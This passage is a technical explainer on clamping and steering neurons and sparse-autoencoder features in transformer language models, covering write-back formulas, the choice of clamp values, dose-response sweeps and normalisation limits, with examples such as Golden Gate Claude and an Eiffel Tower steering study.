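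The role of the unit may matter as much as its depth. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly analyse the input from features that mainly affect the output. It is hard to tell which kind a feature is from a description based on the texts that activate it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore chose their feature by its effect. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens while Phi-3 Mini refused a request for a Molotov cocktail manual. They clamped candidates from this set to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and measured how often the model refused. Some raised the refusal rate and others did not, although all had been active during the original refusal.

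### Writing an SAE feature back into the stream

To clamp an SAE feature, the researcher must write the change back into the model's own vector x. The formula for doing so follows from splitting x into the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the error e that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

x = x̂ + e

Replacing fᵢ(x) with c changes only that feature's term of the reconstruction, which becomes

x̂′ = x̂ + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

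Adding the original error back gives the vector that the later layers receive:

x′ = x̂′ + e = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Templeton and colleagues introduced this procedure for Claude 3 Sonnet, and both O'Brien and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen adopted it.

The error is often large. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the model's activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent in the error. Passing on x̂′ alone would delete the error, and the researcher could mistake the resulting damage for an effect of the feature.

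In the small network with the tokens "road" and "bridge", the stream is (1, 7) and the logit difference is 1.20. Suppose an SAE describes the stream with one feature, whose direction is (0, 1) and whose activation is 6. The reconstruction is (0, 6) and the error is (1, 1). If the researcher clamps the feature to 10 and keeps the error, the stream becomes (1, 11) and the logit difference rises to 1.28, an effect of 0.08. Without the error, the stream becomes (0, 10) and the difference is 1.41, an apparent effect of 0.21. But the difference would also be 1.41 if the researcher dropped the error and left the feature at 6, so the whole apparent effect comes from dropping the error.

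Setting c to the feature's natural activation is therefore a simple check on the code, because x′ then equals x and the output should exactly match that of an unmodified run.

When a researcher sets a feature's coefficient to c, the SAE may read more or less than c from the edited vector, and it may also find changes in features with similar directions. This is because the SAE detects a feature with one set of weights, the encoder, and writes it with another, the decoder, which holds the feature directions. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder's vectors as the better representation of a feature, because the encoder's weights may also reflect whatever helps to tell the feature apart from other signals. Later components of the network may also detect an amount other than c. The researcher can even make c negative, although the encoder never produces a negative activation. Templeton and colleagues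 used negative values to subtract a feature direction from the stream.

Steering with a coefficient of α adds αdᵢ regardless of the feature's current activation. When the feature is inactive, steering by 10 and clamping to 10 are the same. Wu and colleagues nevertheless found a surprisingly clear difference, with an average score of 0.165 for steering and 0.088 for clamping. A variant that clamped the feature only when it was below the target scored 0.090. Their printed formula omits the encoder's final threshold. If their code did the same, features that should count as inactive would have had non-zero activations, and the two methods would have differed on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen later clamped features on the same benchmark, but they selected the features with labelled data and tuned the value for each one. Their scores came close to those of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, which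 suggests that the choice of features and values accounted for much of the earlier result for clamping.

### Token positions, prompt and reply

A transformer computes a separate residual stream for each token, and attention lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's representation of "bar" is the same in both, because the words that settle its meaning come later. Likewise, a clamp at "metal" can affect only that position and later ones, so it cannot change the representation of "bar".

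Since later tokens never alter earlier representations, the model can store its results for the prompt and reuse them while it writes the reply. A clamp can thus have effects that outlast it, and a researcher has three main options:

- Clamping during the prompt only leaves altered representations in storage. The model reads them while it writes, although nothing interferes with the reply's own positions.
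- Clamping during the reply only lets the model process the question normally and then changes how it answers. The first token of the reply is an exception. The model predicts it at the last position of the prompt, so a clamp that starts at the first position of the reply comes too late to affect it.
- Clamping throughout affects both reading and writing. Templeton and colleagues do this on every input and at every token, and Jørgensen and Hansen include even the special token that marks the start of the text.

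Clamping a feature at every position is simplest, but it creates a pattern that ordinary text is unlikely to produce. A bridge feature is normally active on some words and inactive on others, and later layers can use the difference to locate mentions of a bridge. Clamping erases this information by giving the feature the same value at every position, whereas steering raises the feature by the same amount everywhere and so preserves the differences.

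Clamping a single position is more precise, but the result depends heavily on the choice of position, as in Shafran and Geva's coloured-boxes example.

In code, a clamp is usually a short function that the software calls each time the model finishes the chosen layer. For an SAE feature i, it looks roughly like this:

```
def clamp(x, position):
    if position in chosen_positions:
        f = encode(x)[i]             # natural activation
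        x = x + (c - f) * d[i]       # the SAE's error stays in x
    return x

attach(clamp, layer)                 # before the model reads the prompt
reply = generate(prompt)
detach(clamp)
```

For a neuron, a single assignment such as `u[n] = c` replaces the two lines that compute and apply the change. Attaching the function after the model has processed the prompt would apply the clamp only during the reply, even if the researcher meant to apply it during the prompt too.

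### The dog and California neurons

*Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) reports an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in which most of these choices matter. The model is gated and has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Davies wanted a quick way to find neurons devoted to a single concept without training an SAE or recording activations on a large set of texts.

The method uses only the model's weights. A neuron that detects dogs in the residual stream should have up-projection weights that point in roughly the same direction as the model's representation of "dog". Davies therefore passed each neuron's up-projection weights through the LM-head, the last part of the model, as if they were a finished residual stream. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Davies scored each neuron for "dog" by dividing that token's probability by the average probability of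 the neuron's top 100 tokens. Decoding all the neurons took less than eight seconds on one graphics card.

A few neurons stood out. The strongest neuron for "dog" was number 1,442 in layer 26, whose top tokens also included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. The strongest for "California" was number 313 in layer 32, whose top tokens also included "Sacramento" and "LA". Davies counts layers from 1, so layer 32 is the last. In software that counts from 0, the two layers are 25 and 31.

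The method decodes a neuron's input weights, which indicate what the neuron responds to. Geva and colleagues decoded output vectors, which indicate what a neuron promotes. Davies therefore needed a causal test of whether the neurons also influence the words they respond to.

Davies first clamped each neuron to a range of values from −500 to 500 in the pre-trained model, before any training as an assistant, and recorded the probability of the next token. On the prompt "My favourite animal is", strongly negative values of the dog neuron reduced the probability of "dog" to zero, and strongly positive ones raised it above 0.9. On "I live in", however, strongly negative values of the California neuron brought the probability of "California" close to 1. The probability also changed much more steeply than it did for the dog neuron, which Davies attributes to the California neuron's place in the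 final layer.

The second test used the Instruct version of the model, which Meta had trained further to act as an assistant. Davies first checked whether the neurons had kept their roles and found that 75.4 per cent of all neurons, including the dog neuron, had the same top token in both versions. Davies then clamped the dog neuron at 145, described as arbitrarily high, and asked the model "What is your favourite animal?"

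The paper prints five replies from each condition. Without the clamp, the model chose elephants, a cat, dogs and a sloth, and in one reply it discussed the question without choosing. With the clamp, all five replies were about dogs. They were mostly fluent and varied, but one contained the malformed word "houndshounds". Davies writes that the clamped model always answered with dogs, but does not state how many replies this covers.

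Davies searched for a "Dumbledore" neuron and found a more general "wizard" neuron. Clamping it made the model name wizards other than Dumbledore as its favourite characters. The effect matched what the neuron's weights encoded rather than what Davies had been looking for, which is some further evidence that the decoding method works.

Davies calls these up-projection neurons and describes clamping their output, which most naturally means that the clamp fixed u and left the gate free. If so, clamping the dog neuron to 145 did not fix its contribution, because the gate still scaled that value at each token. The contribution could have been near zero at some tokens and negative at others.

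The structure of a gated neuron also suggests two possible reasons why the California neuron needed a negative value, though Davies tests neither. First, its output weights may point away from "California", since the model's design doesn't require a neuron to write the same concept that it reads. With an open gate, a positive u would then lower the logit for "California" and a negative u would raise it.

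Gerstner and Schütze use the term "depletion neurons" for neurons that weaken the concept they detect. They compared up-projection and output weights in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In every model, the typical neuron's two weight vectors pointed in similar directions in the early layers and in opposing directions in the last ones. Depletion is therefore a plausible explanation for neuron 313 in layer 32, but the general tendency doesn't prove that this neuron is a depletion neuron. If it is, it ordinarily makes "California" less likely when the context suggests that word, and the clamp would have produced the word by forcing the neuron into the opposite of its usual state.

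The other possible explanation is that the gate value g was slightly negative on "I live in". SiLU(g) would then also be negative and reverse the sign of u, even if the output weights favour "California". Since SiLU never falls below about −0.28, clamping u at −500 could give an effective dose of up to 139. To decide between the explanations, it would help to measure g at the last word of the prompt and the logit that "California" receives when the LM-head decodes the neuron's output weights.

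Davies does not give the natural range of either neuron. Since u has no absolute unit, a reader cannot tell whether 145 is twice the dog neuron's usual maximum or a hundred times as large. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released a public database that describes every neuron in the Instruct model and shows texts that activate it. The database would be a good place to look for the range, provided it records the same quantity that Davies clamped. Davies also reports no control neuron, meaning an unrelated neuron clamped to the same values. A control would show how much of the change could come from clamping any neuron that far.

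## Choosing how large the value should be

A clamped value such as Davies's 145 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Researchers compare clamped values with the unit's typical value when its concept is present, a quantile of its natural values, its highest value in a sample, or the length of the residual stream. The same clamp can look moderate by one of these measures and enormous by another. In the small network, neuron A stayed between 0 and 4 over a thousand inputs, so a clamp at 10 is 2.5 times its maximum. But A's output vector (−1, 3) has a length of about 3.16, so the clamp adds a vector of length 31.6, which is ten times the length of the residual stream at (3, 1).

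### The typical value when the concept is present

The most cautious choice is a value that the unit often takes when the concept appears in a text. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, used such values to make GPT-2 write about chosen concepts. For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 100 to 1,000 that do not. They scored each unit by how well its highest activation in a sentence separated the two groups. They called the best-scoring units the concept's "expert units" and clamped the top k, each to its own average over the sentences that contain the concept.

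Since each clamped value is fixed, the strength of the intervention depends on how many experts are clamped. The researchers clamped experts for birds in GPT-2 Large while it continued the words "Once upon a time". With 40 experts, the continuation still contained no birds. With 60 it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200 it broke down into repeating the word "bird". Those 200 units are only 0.048 per cent of the 414,720 that the researchers analysed. Even when each unit has an ordinary value, the text may not be ordinary, because hundreds of units at those values can form a combination that no real sentence produces.

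In a second experiment, Suau and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium 1,037 sentence openings about occupations, such as "The nurse said that", and counted how many experts for "man" or "woman" they had to clamp to make "he" and "she" equally likely. The median was about 4 experts for "man" and 15 for "woman". The number depended on how strongly the opening favoured the other pronoun. Of the 16 openings that needed more than 20 "man" experts, 15 were about nurses. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that a push has less effect on words that are implausible in their context.

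The researchers also clamped other sets of 30 units for two openings, one about a nurse and one about a doctor. The top 30 experts changed the pronoun more than any lower-ranked group they tried, and more than random sets did on average. The effect therefore depended on which units they clamped as well as how many.

A "typical value" also depends on how the researcher reduces a unit's activations across a sentence to one number. If the activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2, the maximum is 6 and the average is 2. Suau and colleagues use the maximum, so their clamp holds a unit at its typical peak, even on tokens where its activation would usually be much lower.

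In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to whole languages. They recorded each neuron's average activation over a text instead, because they wanted neurons that respond throughout a text. Using 500 texts in each of six languages, they selected, for each language, the 1,000 neurons whose activations best indicated that a text was in that language and the 1,000 that best indicated it was not. They then clamped each of the 2,000 to its median activation on texts in that language and had the model generate text without a prompt.

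In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, the share of German texts rose from 0 to 95 per cent. Averaged over the six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9.3 to 88.3 per cent. In Llama 2 7B, this average rose only from 14.5 to 35.7 per cent. One possible reason is that two thousand neurons are 0.9 per cent of those in XGLM-564M but only 0.15 per cent of those in Llama 2 7B, so the intervention changed a smaller share of the model. Another is that Llama 2 had learned mostly from English text. Kojima and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

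The effect of a fixed clamp value again depended on the prompt. When Llama 2 7B had to translate a sentence into an unnamed "target language", clamping the German neurons raised the share of German answers from 0 to 66 per cent and brought the translations much closer to the reference versions. When the prompt specified German, clamping the French neurons produced French only 3 per cent of the time.

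These percentages come from an automatic language classifier, which does not check whether the text makes sense. One printed sample from XGLM-564M under the Spanish clamp is a repetitive list of South American countries. Kojima and colleagues therefore measured quality separately while they varied the number of clamped neurons. Clamping more neurons generally produced more text in the target language, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. Beyond that, the text got worse, and eventually the sentences broke down.

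A typical value suits a researcher who wants to know what a unit does on ordinary inputs, since each clamped unit at least stays within its natural range. But clamping one unit to a typical value may have no visible effect, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the unit does nothing.

### Quantiles

Kojima and colleagues used the median, which is the 50th percentile, but a researcher can use any other percentile. The 95th, for example, is a strong value that the unit still exceeds on one token in twenty. A percentile is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum, and it has the same meaning for every unit, even when one neuron's activations are a hundred times as large as another's. However, every percentile lies within the sample's range, so percentiles cannot measure how far outside that range a clamped value is.

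Quantiles also need care with SAE features, which are inactive on most tokens. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, studied a feature for the Eiffel Tower that is active on only 0.007 per cent of tokens, so even its 99.99th percentile over all tokens is zero. The researcher has to calculate the quantile over only the tokens where the feature is active, or only those where the concept is present, and state which. These two sets of tokens can differ, because a feature may be inactive on some mentions of its concept and active on text about something else.

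### Multiples of the maximum

Templeton and colleagues expressed their clamp values as multiples of a feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data. In their best-known example, they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a model altered in this way for 24 hours in May 2024, in a research demo called *Golden Gate Claude*.

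Other features needed smaller multiples. The researchers set a feature for errors in computer code to three times its maximum while the model processed a correct program, and the model produced a false error message. When they set the feature to −5 times its maximum on a program with a misspelt variable, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the mistake. They also set a feature for addition to five times its maximum while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum.

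These examples are stronger evidence than a general drift towards a topic because the altered answers are specific. A model whose computation was merely disrupted would be unlikely to give the correct result of a different operation.

Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results usually required values beyond the observed range. They mostly tried multiples between −10 and 10, and the multiple needed varied by feature. At about ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Quality can suffer well before that point. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, a reply drifts from nursing to primary-school teaching at a steering factor of 12.

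They suspect that such high values are necessary because they changed one feature at a time, whereas on ordinary text a feature is often active together with several related ones. The neuron experiments are consistent with this, since Suau et al. and Kojima et al. clamped anywhere from a few to thousands of units at once and got large effects from ordinary values. An extreme value on a single unit may compensate for the absence of the others, but it does not recreate the state in which they are all active.

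The maximum observed activation is a convenient unit because public databases often list it and multiples of it do not depend on the scale of an SAE or a neuron's weights. But it depends on a single token in one sample, and a larger sample can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The sample may also differ from the prompts in the experiment. For example, Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on ordinary text without conversations between a user and an assistant, then ran their clamping experiments on conversations.

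### What the bridge feature does at ordinary strength

Critics of the bridge example object that the feature's name describes only its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate the text at about 1,000 of the feature's activations, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (cleanly identified by the feature). The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, and the critics interpret these ratings to mean that the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge.

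Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for the weak activations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present, the feature may respond less to related ideas than to central examples, or the SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly. The researchers do not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they point out that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also report that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific while adding little to the SAE's reconstruction error.

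This is a reasonable defence of the name, but it does not answer the objection to the experiment. Clamping the feature at ten times its maximum shows what it can cause at a strength it never reached in the sample, while the objection concerns its effect at, say, a tenth of its maximum on a text about a different monument. A researcher could test this by removing the weak activation from such texts, or by clamping the feature at a tenth of its maximum on texts where it is inactive, and measuring small changes in the logits. If neither intervention made a difference, the weak activations would probably be unimportant. If the weak activations changed what the model wrote about other monuments, "Golden Gate Bridge" would be too narrow a name for the feature's role.

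### A fraction of the residual stream's length

The effect of a clamp also depends on how large the vector it adds is compared with the residual stream. An SAE's feature directions usually have a length of 1, so clamping an inactive feature to 8 adds a vector of length 8. Dividing that length by the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer gives a fraction that researchers can compare across features, layers and models. For a neuron, the length of the added vector is the size of the change in activation times the length of the neuron's output vector. Multiplying by the output vector's length removes the arbitrary scale of the activation.

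Louapre, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, used this measure to try to reproduce the bridge demo with the Eiffel Tower as the concept. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the open model in which Davies clamped the dog neuron. The chosen feature comes from an SAE for layer 15 of the model's 32 layers, and its maximum activation in the training data was 4.77. The six strongest examples on its public page range from 4.67 to 4.77, so the maximum is not a single outlier.

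Louapre measured the length of the residual stream on the opening lines of *Moby Dick*. It grew roughly in line with the layer number and was about 15 at layer 15. Louapre then searched values from zero up to about the stream's length, so that the added vector would not overwhelm what was already there. At each value, the model answered 50 prompts while Louapre added that multiple of the feature direction to the stream. This is steering, but it is equivalent to clamping on tokens where the feature is inactive, which is nearly all of them.

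A second model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on mentioning the tower, following the instruction, and fluency. At values below 5, the first model behaved almost as usual. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but its scores for following the instruction and fluency fell abruptly. The main change came between 7 and 9, or about half the stream's length. At higher values, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E".

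The table gives several values for this feature by two yardsticks.

| Value | Multiple of the maximum | Fraction of the stream's length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.77 | 1.0 | 0.32 | Almost normal behaviour |
| 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.57 | Best overall score |
| 11 | 2.3 | 0.73 | Useful on one prompt, gibberish on another |
| Above 20 | Above 4.2 | Above 1.3 | Gibberish almost every time |
| 47.7 | 10 | 3.2 | The multiple used for the bridge feature |

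In the first row, adding as much of the feature as the most tower-related text in the sample contains did not make the model mention the tower. A visible effect appeared just above the natural range. The experiment therefore shows that this direction can make the model write about the Eiffel Tower, but it gives little evidence that the feature does so by itself at ordinary strength. Smaller effects may exist within the natural range, since a three-point score cannot detect slight changes in the logits.

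Even the best value, 8.5, did not work reliably. Louapre chose it by combining the three scores for each answer with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the scores is zero. On a simple average, the unmodified model would have done better, because it scores about 0, 2 and 2, which averages 1.33, while the steered model's averages at 8.5 were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, or 1.05 overall. On a larger set of 400 prompts, the harmonic mean at 8.5 averaged 0.44. The harmonic mean is at least 1 for any answer without a zero, so at least 56 per cent of the answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion. Instructing the model to mention the tower in every reply gave an average of 1.67.

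The best value also differed between prompts. In response to "Who are you?", the model's output described it as a large metal structure at 8 and was gibberish at 11. When the prompt asked for business ideas, a value of 8 had no obvious effect, but the response mentioned the tower at 11.

### Why ten times the maximum did not transfer

The bridge recipe may fail in Llama because the vector it adds is too large. Ten times the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is 47.7, which makes the added vector about three times as long as the whole activation vector. The next normalisation layer then shrinks everything else in the residual stream to a small fraction of its usual size.

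The same multiple could be a much smaller dose in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the model's activations so that the average squared length equals D, the number of dimensions in the stream. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, but suppose D were 10,000, so that a typical length was 100. A feature with a maximum of 5 would then reach half the stream's length at ten times its maximum. Its maximum would be a twentieth of the stream's length, compared with about a third for the Eiffel Tower feature. "Ten times the maximum" in one model can therefore be nearly the same dose as "1.8 times the maximum" in another.

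Claude may instead tolerate larger disturbances than Llama. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* raises this possibility for a different experiment, on a much larger Llama model. Comparing Claude and Llama at equal fractions of the stream's length would help to test it. The models would differ in tolerance if Claude remained fluent at three times the length, but if it broke down at about the same fraction as Llama, the difference would come only from how the disturbances were measured.

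Louapre also tested whether clamping several features at once worked better than clamping one. Clamping eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers slightly improved fluency and instruction-following but slightly reduced mentions of the tower. Louapre suggests that the features may have been redundant, or that the search may have missed the best combination of values. Templeton and colleagues' explanation for extreme values concerns different features with related meanings, which for the tower might include Paris or tall buildings. Louapre deliberately excluded such features, so the result does not refute that explanation.

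### Clamping compared with adding

Researchers disagree about whether clamping works better than steering by adding a value. Louapre compared the two at a value of 8.5 and found that clamping produced more mentions of the tower without harming the other scores. Earlier, in AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that adding scored nearly twice as high as clamping.

In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues also found that adding to activations worked better than replacing them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six everyday questions in each of 21 languages and tried to make it answer in a different one. They either replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with their averages on text in that language, or added those averages to the current activations. With the largest set of neurons, adding succeeded in 43.3 per cent of cases and replacing in 32.8 per cent. When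 they also switched off the neurons of the question's language, the figures rose to 55.4 and 42.8 per cent.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that adding each neuron's average value to its current value disrupts the model less than replacing the current value with the average, because adding preserves the variation in its activity. That is plausible, but the advantage of adding might come partly from higher final values. If a neuron's current value is 2 and its average is 3, replacing gives 3 and adding gives 5.

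The size of the resulting activation may also explain Louapre's result. Adding and clamping differ only once the reply mentions the tower and the feature becomes active by itself. If the feature reaches its maximum of 4.77, adding 8.5 takes it to about 13.3, well into the range where the output collapsed, while clamping holds it at 8.5. Louapre mentions this possibility but notes that clamping improved only the mentions of the tower, not fluency, which one would also expect to improve.

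Louapre's other hypothesis is that the model has "suppressor" features that counteract the intervention, and that clamping overrides them. This is less likely, because clamping adds only the difference between the chosen value and the feature's natural activation. If Louapre read that activation from the SAE's encoder, it is never negative, so clamping never adds more than steering does. A clamp at layer 15 also cannot prevent later layers from counteracting it.

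These results do not show that either method is better in general, because the models, concepts and ways of choosing units differ. The best amount to add also may not be the best value to clamp to, and Louapre tested clamping only at a value chosen for adding. A fair comparison would test each method over a range of values on the same prompts, then compare the best result from each. Clamping has an advantage for studying the effect of a particular value, because the researcher knows the final activation in advance.

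### Designing a sweep

No rule gives the right value in advance, so a researcher should run a sweep, which means testing a series of values. Plotting the measured effect against the clamped value gives a dose-response curve, which can show where the effect begins, whether it changes direction and where the output breaks down.

The first step is to measure the unit's natural range on text that resembles the test prompts, including conversations if the model is a chatbot. It helps to record how often the unit is active, its maximum, and its median and a high percentile where the concept is present, along with the same figures for text without the concept. The researcher also needs the typical length (norm) of the residual stream vector at the chosen layer, measured over many different texts.

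The next step is to space the values, with several inside the natural range because only those can show what the unit does at ordinary strength. Above the maximum, doubling the value each time covers a wide range with few runs. A second pass with smaller steps should then cover any interval where the behaviour changes sharply. For the Eiffel Tower feature, doubling goes from 4.8 to 9.5 and skips most of the interval in which the model's behaviour changed.

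It is also necessary to test negative values. The code-error feature had opposite effects at positive and negative values, and Davies's California neuron promoted its word only at negative ones. Kojima and colleagues found that when they clamped only the 1,000 neurons that best indicate Chinese in the multilingual model BLOOM-1b7, the model produced Chinese 1 per cent of the time. When they clamped only the 1,000 that best indicate that text is not Chinese, which tend to be negative on Chinese text, it produced Chinese 89 per cent of the time. Negative values are normal for many neurons but always out of range for an SAE feature.

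A sweep for the Eiffel Tower feature could look like this:

| Value | Multiple of the maximum | Fraction of the stream's length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.5 and −4.8 | −2 and −1 | −0.64 and −0.32 | Whether the opposite push suppresses the concept |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Ablation, which matters only where the feature is active |
| 1.2 and 2.4 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.08 and 0.16 | Effects at ordinary strength |
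| 4.8 | 1 | 0.32 | The top of the natural range |
| 5 to 10, in steps of 0.5 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | The interval where the behaviour changes |
| 19 and 38 | 4 and 8 | 1.3 and 2.5 | Where and how the output breaks down |

Every value should be tested on the same prompts, with enough of them to distinguish neighbouring values. By Louapre's formula for comparing two averages, 400 prompts per value can detect differences as small as about 0.14 standard deviations, while 50 can detect only differences of about 0.39 or more. The first sweep used 50, so it is better evidence for a best value between 7 and 9 than for exactly 8.5. The prompts used to choose the best value should also be separate from those used to evaluate it, because the highest score may be partly due to luck. Louapre split about 800 instructions into two halves for this reason.

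Researchers should report each clamped value both as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation and as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. "Clamped to 8.5" is of little use to someone with a different model. If the report adds that 8.5 is 1.8 times the feature's maximum and 0.57 times the stream's norm, the reader can tell that the value is out of range for the feature and can calculate a comparable value to try first.

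## What happens inside a transformer as the value grows

The length of the residual stream is a useful yardstick for a clamp because normalisation layers discard length and keep only direction. Clamping a neuron with output weights w from its natural activation a to c turns the stream h into

(h − aw) + cw

The part in brackets is everything else in the stream and doesn't depend on c, so only the term cw grows with the clamped value. For an SAE feature, w is the feature direction.

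### What the next layer receives

Suppose the rest of the stream is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), so the clamp adds c to the first coordinate. Dividing by the root mean square then gives the following.

| Clamped value | Stream | Root mean square | Input to the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 3.54 | (0.85, 1.13) |
| 10 | (13, 4) | 9.62 | (1.35, 0.42) |
| 100 | (103, 4) | 72.9 | (1.41, 0.05) |

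The second coordinate of the stream is 4 throughout, but the next layer receives it as 1.13, then 0.42, then 0.05, because the clamp increases the number that normalisation divides by. In the last row, a later neuron that depends on this coordinate gets about a twentieth of its usual input. After normalisation, the first coordinate rises only from 1.35 to 1.41 between the last two rows, and it can never exceed √2. Beyond a certain point, raising the clamped value mainly weakens the other information that reaches the next layer.

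Later layers also have less influence on the stream's direction. Suppose a later layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream. The unclamped stream (3, 4) has a length of 5, so the addition turns it by 45 degrees. With the clamp at 100, the same addition turns the stream by less than 3 degrees.

If cw is r times as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, the rest keeps 1/√(1 + r²) of its usual size after normalisation. That is 89 per cent when r is 0.5, 71 per cent when r is 1, and 10 per cent when r is 10. Because the effect depends on relative size, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets steering strengths as fractions of the stream's length, from 0 to 1. The shrinkage is mild across that range, so it alone is unlikely to explain why the Eiffel Tower model broke down at a steering strength not far above half the stream's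 length. The later layers' responses to an unfamiliar input probably matter more in that case.

### The limit for very large values

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what happens when the added vector grows without limit. They study steering, but a clamp differs from it only by the fixed term −aw, so their proof carries over:

1. Each later layer adds its output to the stream. The final stream is therefore h′ + cw + R(c), where h′ is h − aw and R(c) is the sum of all the later layers' outputs.
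2. R(c) stays bounded. Normalisation gives each layer an input of standard size, however long the stream is. Attention and neuron layers are continuous functions, which cannot produce arbitrarily large outputs from inputs of limited size. The network has finitely many layers, so a single constant limits their total output for every c.
3. Dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its normalised form. For positive c, the final normalisation therefore gives the same result for the final stream as for w + (h′ + R(c))/c. The numerator is bounded, so the fraction shrinks to zero and only w remains.

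If N is the final normalisation and U is the matrix that turns its output into logits, the logits tend to U·N(w) for large positive c and to U·N(−w) for large negative c. Neither limit depends on the prompt, so every prompt leads to the same logits. If the clamp stays on during the reply, every position in the reply has those logits too, and a model that always picks the top token would repeat it forever. This fits the endless repetition that Templeton and colleagues and Louapre observed at their highest values.

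In the small network with the tokens "road" and "bridge", neuron A adds (−1, 3) multiplied by its activation. As the clamp value grows, the logits therefore approach −0.45 for "road" and 1.34 for "bridge", and the probability of "bridge" approaches its upper limit of 86 per cent. It is already 84 per cent at a clamp of 10.

The logit difference can also overshoot its limit as the clamp value becomes more extreme. Clamping A to −2 turns the stream into (5, −5) and gives a logit difference of −2. At more negative clamp values the difference rises back towards −1.79, so clamping to −2 suppresses "bridge" more than clamping to −1,000 does. No later neuron in this network responds to the clamp, so the curve bends only because of normalisation.

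With root-mean-square normalisation, N(−w) = −N(w). The logits at one end of the curve are therefore the negatives of those at the other, so the most likely token at one end is the least likely at the other. LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates, has a similar limit unless all the coordinates of w are equal.

### One position, and layers with normalised outputs

The proof requires a push at every position. If the researcher clamps only one token, the limit applies only to the prediction made at that token. The clamp affects later positions only through attention, which reads the clamped position after normalisation. As c grows, the vectors that later positions can read from it approach a fixed set, while their own residual streams keep their ordinary length and content. Their logits also level off, but at a level that still depends on the prompt.

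The place of the normalisation layers matters too. In the common design, called Pre-LN, a layer normalises its input but not its output:

x + Module(N(x))

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, analyse a newer design that normalises both:

x + N(Module(N(x)))

Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise a module's output before adding it to the residual stream, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds that Gemma 3 does too. A clamp on the residual stream has the same limit with or without this normalisation, because the vector cw joins the stream outside the module. A clamp on a neuron has a different limit, because the neuron's output is part of the module's output and is rescaled before it reaches the stream.

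Suppose (3, 4) is the combined output of a layer's other neurons. The table above then shows what the layer adds to the stream, which is (1.41, 0.05) at a clamp of 100. The other neurons' contribution shrinks as the clamp grows, but everything that other layers wrote to the stream keeps its size. The logits level off but still depend on the prompt. Gemma 2 might therefore still produce coherent text with a neuron clamped at 1,000, because its normalization removes most of the added length before the layer's output reaches the stream. The same clamp would produce gibberish in a Pre-LN model such as Llama 3.

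The original transformer used a third design, Post-LN, which normalises the stream itself after each addition. A huge clamp at every position would replace the stream's content with w but keep the stream's length normal. The later layers would process w as if it were a normal state, so the final logits would depend on those layers as well as on w.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

The limit describes only the ends of a dose-response curve. To study the curve's shape, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a much simpler model with no attention, later layers or normalisation. Each text has one vector, which a matrix turns directly into logits. They assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly, that each token belongs to a single concept, and that each text contains tokens of only one concept. The steering vector is the average vector of texts with the target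 concept minus the average vector of texts without it.

Steering with strength α then changes a token's probability from p(z) to

p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the token is after texts with the concept than after the comparison texts. It is positive for the concept's tokens and zero or negative for all others. The table shows an invented example in which "bridge" and "river" belong to the concept and "road" does not.

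| Strength α | "bridge" (M = 2) | "river" (M = 1) | "road" (M = −1) | Whole concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 37.7% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 41.0% | 49.9% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 30.7% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

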